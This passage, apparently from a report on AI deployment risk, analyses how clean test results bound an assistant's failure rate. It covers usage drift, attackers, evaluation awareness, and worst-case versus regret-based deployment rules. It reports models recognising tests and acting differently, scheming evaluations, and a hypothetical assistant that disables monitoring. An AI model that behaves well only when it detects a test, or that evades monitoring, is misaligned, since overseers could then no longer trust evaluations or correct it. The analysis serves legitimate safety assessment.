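To find the cause of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on older ones. Changes in what users wrote mattered less than they had expected. Most of the 21-fold error arose because the simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

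If a change in the mix alone multiplies a failure rate by 2.5, B must be at least 2.5. It could be far larger, because B has to cover every kind of demand and OpenAI tracked only 20 behaviours. The inequality also assumes that the assistant is as likely to fail on a given kind of demand in deployment as in the test. That assumption did not hold in the simulation, so even an accurate value of B would not have prevented the largest error.

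Forecasts based on much older conversations were less accurate, but still informative. Those based on public conversations with earlier ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic. Drift therefore seems to change the rates of fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat by only small factors. The researchers caution that this may not hold when a model gains new abilities or tools, because old conversations contain few requests that would use them.

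The study provides much less information about rare failures. Even with about 700,000 conversations, the audit of GPT-5.4's traffic could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000. That limit assumes the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A new kind of failure could therefore occur an average of about 29 times per million demands.

### Requests chosen to cause failures

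Drift changes the mix of requests unintentionally, but a user who searches for failures changes it on purpose. If that user finds a failing request that made up one in ten million test requests, they can send nothing else. The request is then ten million times as common as it was in the test, so B is ten million. Multiplying the bound of 0.0003 by B gives 3,000, which guarantees nothing because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

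OpenAI's figures give some idea of how different such demands can be from ordinary ones. OpenAI keeps a set of challenging prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the relevant prompts, but in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in real traffic. The first rate is about 1,200 times the second, although the two measurements may not count failures in exactly the same way. Multiplying the assistant's bound by 1,200 would give a failure rate of up to 36%.

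Good results on challenging prompts do not guarantee good results in ordinary use. In the category of help with non-violent crimes, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts but failed in about 11 of every 100,000 replies in real traffic. When failure rates in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, while the simulation predicted it in 12.

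OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and to people deliberately trying to provoke failures. Such results show which model resists attacks better, but to estimate a failure rate in deployment, a developer would also need to know how many users will attack and how hard they will try.

### Systems that recognise a test

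A learned system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It can distort test results even when every demand is one that ordinary users might send, because the system's behaviour can depend on whether it takes the demand to be real use.

We can treat "demands the system takes for real" as one kind of demand in the inequality. Suppose the assistant recognises 99% of test demands as tests and behaves perfectly on them, but takes 95% of deployment demands for real. Demands it takes for real are then 95 times as common in deployment as in the test. The bound rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0285, or 28,500 failures per million demands, because only about 100 of the 10,000 test demands gave evidence about its behaviour in real use. If the assistant recognises every test demand, B has no limit and a longer test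 of the same sort is useless.

Those recognition rates are realistic. In the deployment study, OpenAI gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. They seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. They labelled simulated conversations built from real ones as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, or at most about 14% of the time. That would bring B for the demands taken for real down to about 1.1.

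A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not use that ability otherwise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Given one random record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. The scores are imprecise because the models respond partly to the style of whichever model wrote the record. In one comparison, all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

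Studies also find that many openly available models can recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and real ones. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), larger models are better at detecting tests.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it considers, unprompted, that it might be being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some of its tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published tests for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. OpenAI later used these tests, along with others for cheating on tasks, in the deployment study. In 1.2%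 to 26.8% of test runs, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In 62% to 76% of test runs, it reasoned about how overseers would judge it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Models do not always reveal this awareness in their written reasoning. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always express it. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed more awareness than earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish. It also states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could make unexpressed awareness harder to find.

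If the assistant fails at most r times as often on a demand it takes for real as on the same demand in a test, recognising tests can raise its failure rate by at most a factor of r. With r = 2, the bound would only double, to 0.0006. *EvalDetectBench* cites evidence that r can differ from 1: researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Anthropic judged in May 2026 that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8, which points to a small r for the behaviour Anthropic could observe. The assistant's developer cannot estimate r from the clean test because there were no failures to compare.

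## Whether an adversarial assumption is realistic for deployed AI

A developer cannot test every situation a deployed assistant might encounter, so they have to decide how badly to assume it performs in the untested ones. One option is to reason as if an opponent had chosen whatever the developer does not know. Sometimes there is an opponent, such as a user searching for requests that cause failures, but often there is none, and assuming the worst then needs another justification.

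### Three assumptions without a limit

Writers on this subject use "adversarial" and "unbounded" for at least three different assumptions, and it helps to check whether each one describes any real situation.

An improper prior such as Beta(1, 0) is only a device for calculating the exact confidence bound. Its total weight is infinite, so it cannot describe how failure rates are distributed among the assistants a developer produces.

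The failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1 if the set of priors is unrestricted. A company is in roughly this position when it buys an assistant from a vendor it has no reason to trust, because the vendor could supply an assistant of any quality.

The third assumption allows deployment to differ from the test without limit. An attacker who studies the released assistant and sends only requests that break it comes close to this extreme. But the attacker still has to find those requests, and other people still use the assistant in ordinary ways.

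### Who moves last

In the game that Wald borrowed from von Neumann, each player chooses "in complete ignorance of the other". Nature, one of the players, must choose a failure rate before the test demands are drawn, and every pre-test guarantee depends on this order.

Suppose the vendor is malicious, knows that the company will deploy only after 10,000 clean demands, and wants to cause as many failures as possible. The vendor's best choice is a failure rate near 10⁻⁴, which gives an average of about 37 failures. This is the same worst case as before, so the guarantee already covers it.

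Suppose the vendor can swap the assistant after the test. The vendor submits a good one, waits for it to pass, and then delivers one that always fails. The company gets a million failures, however long the test was.

| What goes wrong | When it is settled | Does the pre-test guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a worse assistant than the developer expected | Before the test | Yes |
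| A vendor knowingly submits a bad assistant | Before the test | Yes |
| Users gradually bring different tasks | After the test | Only if something limits the change |
| An attacker searches the released assistant for failures | After the test | No |
| The developer updates the assistant | After the test | No |
| The assistant behaves well only when it recognises a test | On each demand | No |

The case in the last row is the least familiar. Training fixes the assistant's dispositions before the test, but if the assistant recognises tests, the developer faces much the same problem as with the vendor's swap.

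The risk also depends on whether the process that produced the assistant selected for failure. Suppose that one in 100 possible training runs would produce an assistant that passes the test and then does serious harm. Ordinary training is no more likely to produce that run than any other, so the risk is about 1%. A saboteur who could recognise the bad run and choose it would raise the risk to 100%. The developer therefore needs to know how common such assistants are if training was ordinary, but whether any exist at all if a saboteur could have chosen the run.

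### Reasons for assuming the worst

The adversarial assumption is best justified when a system has an actual opponent. A low failure rate is not reassuring if somebody is looking for the tiny share of requests that cause failures. To dismiss the worst case, the developer would have to argue that nobody is searching or that the bad requests are too hard to find. Users who aren't hostile can have a similar effect, because people trying to get the most out of a system tend to reach its limits.

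A second reason to assume an adversary is that a solution that works under this assumption also works under milder ones. Cryptographers design codes as if an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know that most messages have no eavesdropper. Similarly, a filter on file deletions, like the one mentioned earlier, protects against both careless and malicious requests. This reason applies only when the pessimistic version of a problem can be solved. If it can't, the developer has learned that some further assumption is necessary.

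Researchers also study bad scenarios because their work may matter most there. Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research progresses. A small advance then changes that chance about 25 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may therefore choose to work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. That is a sensible way to choose a research project, but it is no reason to raise the estimate of the assistant's failure rate.

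Some arguments that sound adversarial are about averages. If a system can fail in a hundred independent ways, each with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%. A service that relies on twelve others, each working 95% of the time, has all twelve available only 54% of the time if they fail independently. Engineers can calculate these risks without assuming an adversary.

### Caution without an opponent

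Decision theorists have justified worst-case reasoning without assuming an opponent. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) begin *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

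A set of priors can explain this, but a single prior cannot. Under a single prior, if black and red are equally attractive in urn B, each must have a probability of one half, the same as in urn A. If a person instead thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, the worst case for either colour is a 30% chance of winning, compared with 50% in urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors exactly when the person's preferences satisfy five axioms. Three of the axioms are standard, and two are more distinctive. The standard ones require that the preferences form a consistent ranking, have no sudden jumps, and favour an option that is at least as good in every possible state.

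- *Uncertainty aversion* means that if two options are equally attractive, a random mixture of them is at least as attractive as either. Tossing a coin to choose a colour in urn B gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, so mixing removes the uncertainty.
- *Certainty independence* means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses their order. The usual Bayesian axiom extends this to mixtures with any third option, and so rules out a strict preference for the coin toss.

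The theorem shows that caution is coherent, but it doesn't determine the size of the set of priors. As with gamma-minimax rules, the set can range from a single prior to every prior. The axioms therefore give no reason to consider every prior. An assessor can satisfy every axiom while considering only priors that put 90% of their weight on failure rates up to 10⁻⁵.

### One deployment decision

Suppose the developer gains 1 from each successful demand and loses 1,000 from each failure. If the failure rate is p, the average gain per demand is 1 − 1,001p. Not deploying yields 0, so deployment is better if p is below 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. The table applies five figures from earlier sections to the assistant that handled 10,000 demands without a failure. The last column gives the number of failure-free test demands needed before each method supports deployment.

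| Figure used for the failure rate | Value | Worth of deploying for 1,000,000 demands | Deploy? | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst posterior mean, given 90% prior confidence in 10⁻⁵ | 0.000014 | +986,000 | Yes | 40 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.0001 | +900,000 | Yes | 1,000 |
| 95% confidence bound | 0.0003 | +700,000 | Yes | about 3,000 |
| Minimax estimate, squared error | 0.005 | −4 million | No | about 250,000 |
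| Unrestricted worst case | 1 | −1 billion | No | no number is enough |

The most favourable answer comes from a worst-case calculation. The developer was already 90% confident that the failure rate was a hundred times lower than the decision requires, so 40 demands without a failure are enough to address the remaining 10% of doubt. The figure of 40 is justified only if that initial confidence is.

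After 10,000 clean demands, however, the strength of the developer's prior belief hardly matters. With 10% prior confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ or lower, instead of 90%, the worst posterior mean is about 0.00012, and deployment is still worth about 880,000. The worst posterior mean would exceed the break-even rate only if prior confidence fell below about two in a million. The refusal in the last row therefore depends on assigning practically no prior probability to good assistants.

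The key assumption of the uniform prior is that all failure rates are equally likely, though the same conclusion holds under Jeffreys' prior. The third row uses the confidence bound as if it were the true rate. This convention adds a safety margin, because the value of deployment depends on the expected failure rate rather than on a bound that the rate seldom exceeds.

The minimax estimate leads to the wrong decision because its loss function is unrelated to this problem. It protects against errors at failure rates near 1/2, where the right decision is obvious. A developer who wants a worst-case rule should define the worst case in terms of the money at stake.

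### The cost of never deploying

Choosing the rule with the best worst case has the strange result that we never deploy the assistant, whatever the test shows. Never deploying is worth 0 at every failure rate. Any rule that sometimes deploys has a negative expected worth at some failure rate above the break-even point, because even a bad assistant occasionally passes the test.

The rule that deploys only after a clean test has its largest expected loss when the assistant's failure rate is about 0.0011. An assistant that bad passes only about once in 60,000 tests, so the expected loss over the million demands is only about the value of 1.7 successful demands. A developer who never deploys avoids this loss but gives up the value of as many as 1,000,000 successful demands.

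Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes the same problem with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Someone who wants to minimize the worst possible loss will throw the ladder away, no matter how many tests indicate it is sound. Savage calls this form of the minimax rule "utterly untenable".

Savage defended the minimax rule only when it is applied to what is now usually called *regret*, the amount by which a person falls short of what they could have gained by knowing the truth. He thought the familiar objection that the rule treats nature as a malevolent opponent came from confusing regret with the amount a person loses.

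A related objection from machine learning researchers is that if the correct answers on unseen inputs could be anything, no learning method can reliably predict them better than guessing, and most problems stated that way are impossible. A system that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but such a system may not be available. Some researchers reply that low regret can be achieved in the worst case even where good predictions cannot.

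### Choosing by regret

If the ladder is sound, replacing it has a regret of 2, because the person loses 1 and misses a gain of 1. Using a defective ladder has a regret of 9. Neither choice has zero regret in both cases, so a good test can now affect the decision.

For the assistant, the regret from wrongly deploying is the money lost, and the regret from wrongly refusing is the money forgone. The table compares four rules by their worst expected results across all failure rates.

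| Rule | Lowest expected worth | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Deploy only after a clean test | −1.7 | 693,000 |
| Deploy after at most nine failures | −51,000 | 57,000 |
| Always deploy | −1 billion | 1 billion |

The clean-test rule has a large regret because it rejects good assistants. An assistant that fails 2.2 times in 10,000 demands would be worth about 780,000, but it passes only 11% of the time. The minimax-regret rule is close to the one in the third row. It deploys an assistant that fails up to nine times, and deploys one that fails exactly ten times with probability about one in seven. This lowers the largest regret to about 54,000. With a test of a million demands, the minimax regret would be about 5,400.

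Savage found the minimax rule most acceptable in cases like this, where its largest regret is small compared with the regret that other serious options could lead to. A person can then defend the choice without settling on a prior, because the most they can expect to lose by it is small. He thought cheap observation made such cases common. Without observations, the rule is much less attractive. For example, a person following it in the early 1950s would have tossed a coin to decide whether to accept an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970.

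The rule can also apply to people who disagree. Suppose a developer is certain that the assistant's failure rate is 10⁻⁵ and a critic is certain that it is 0.002. If they agree to deploy after at most three failures in 10,000 demands, each expects a regret of no more than about 4 over the million demands, because each thinks the test will almost surely lead to the decision they favor. But the agreement is attractive to both only before the test. If there are no failures, the critic will still believe that deployment will lose about a million, and will want to back out. Savage saw this as a serious objection to using the rule for groups whose members never agreed to it.

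Adding an option can also reverse the order in which minimax regret ranks the others, an awkward property that Savage credits to Herman Chernoff. Suppose deploying gains 6 if the assistant is good and loses 4 if it is bad, while refusing is worth 0. The largest regret is 4 for deploying and 6 for refusing, so the developer deploys. Suppose a third option loses 20 if the assistant is good and gains 5 if it is bad. The largest regret for deploying rises to 9 while refusing stays at 6, so the developer now refuses, even though the developer would never choose the new option, whose largest regret is 26. (This leaves out randomized choices.) Savage concluded that the rule cannot be said to pick the best option and is at most a useful rule of thumb.

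Even a minimax-regret rule ignores the results of some experiments when there are three or more possible states.

### Assuming the worst only where evidence runs out

An assessor can rely on the assumptions they trust and take the worst case over whatever those assumptions leave open. Some researchers call this middle ground between a complete prior and an unrestricted worst case *partial specification*.

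In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) give the example of an experiment run by two teams. The researcher trusts the first team to have followed the protocol but suspects that the second did not. The worst case then covers every possible distribution of the second team's data, including those with dependent observations, but the first team's data must still fit the model.

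Suppose two contractors each graded half of the assistant's 10,000 answers, and the developer trusts only one of them. If the other contractor's grades could be wrong in any way, the developer can do no better than ignore them. The remaining 5,000 clean demands give a 95% upper bound of about 0.0006 on the failure rate, and deployment is still worth about 400,000 at that rate. If the developer trusted neither contractor, it would have no evidence.

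An assessor can also treat some departures from the model as less plausible than others, without ruling any out. The criterion that Andrews and colleagues develop combines firm constraints with a penalty that increases as a distribution moves away from the model. The worst case is the highest value of

expected loss − w × (distance from the model),

where w sets how heavy the penalty is and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

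Suppose a system faces a single demand and its modelled failure rate is 10⁻⁴. If w is 1,000, the worst-case rate is about 2.7 times the modelled rate, and deployment is still worthwhile. If w is 100, the worst-case rate is about 69%, and the developer should not deploy. The decision changes when w is about 280. The formula doesn't determine the right w, so the developer has to judge how wrong the model could be.

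The developer can check its beliefs about deployment against the decision in the same way. Given the bound of 0.0003, deployment is worthwhile in the worst case as long as no kind of demand becomes more than 3.3 times as common as in the test. It is also worthwhile if entirely new kinds of demand make up less than about 7 in 10,000 demands, even if the assistant fails on all of them. The second limit also applies to attacks, so the developer can tolerate successful attacks on up to about 7 demands in 10,000 without knowing how attackers will find them. The developer can investigate whether traffic is likely to stay within these limits, but can't investigate a general claim that the worst could happen.

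*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning from AI alignment research, applies the same principle to an agent that learns as it goes. The agent has a prior over partial descriptions of the world, rather than the complete descriptions an ordinary Bayesian agent uses. Each partial description fixes some regularities and leaves the rest open. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a description leaves open, but still weighs the descriptions by their probabilities.

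An infra-Bayesian agent can reason about the worst case without being paralysed by everything that could go wrong, which is a common worry about such reasoning. For example, a person could always suffer a stroke in the next few seconds, but the agent can learn a law that limits how often strokes occur, even if it cannot predict any particular one. Similarly, it could learn that the assistant fails on at most one ordinary demand in 1,000 and assume the worst only about which demands those will be.

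Partial descriptions also help when the agent's list omits the truth, as when the guardrail's list of powers of ten omitted the true failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A list of ranges would include that rate in the range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The bound would be higher, however, because while that range remains plausible the guardrail has to report its upper end, 10⁻³, which is slightly above the break-even rate. A range or a law can also be wrong, and assuming the worst about everything else does not protect against that error.

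The worst case can also be limited to the failures that matter most. An assistant that gives a confused answer to a strange request usually does limited harm, but one that competently pursues a goal its developers never intended could do far more. It may be feasible to rule out the pursuit of unintended goals for every input even if confused answers are unavoidable. Wald allowed for this sort of division. He suggested that when some errors cause deaths and others only lose money, a statistician may want to set a fixed limit on the probability of some errors and choose the best rule within that limit. For example, if the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of releasing any assistant that fails more often than the break-even rate, the test may contain up to four failures.

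### When the developer can move again

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer deploys the assistant once and does not intervene during the million demands that follow. In practice, a developer can often withdraw the assistant, and so can respond after the attacker acts.

Suppose the developer keeps a running balance, adding 1 for each success and subtracting 1,000 for each failure, and withdraws the assistant if the balance falls to −10,000 or below. The balance is above −10,000 before each failure, so the total loss is always less than 11,000. This holds even if the assistant fails every time, attackers choose every request, or the assistant behaved well in testing only because it recognised the test. The rule reduces the unrestricted worst-case loss from a billion to less than 11,000 without requiring a prior.

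The limit would almost never affect a good developer. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.0003 would have about a one in a billion chance of reaching it, even in an unlimited deployment, and a better assistant would have an even smaller chance.

The calculation holds only if the developer notices each failure, can stop the assistant before the next one, and knows the maximum cost per failure. When thousands of copies run at once, they may all fail before the developer can stop them. If failures take a week to discover and the assistant handles 10,000 demands a day, an attacker could cause 70,000 failures in that time, at a cost of 70 million.

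A failure that does irreversible damage violates the third condition. If the assistant could disable the monitoring or cause a disaster in a single step, withdrawing it afterwards would not limit the loss, and the developer would again have to decide once, before the opponent moves. An adversarial assumption is most realistic for such failures when somebody, or the assistant itself, may be looking for them. For ordinary mistakes that the developer can detect and stop in time, the clean test, together with a limit on how far the traffic can shift and a rule for withdrawal, is enough to justify deployment at these prices.
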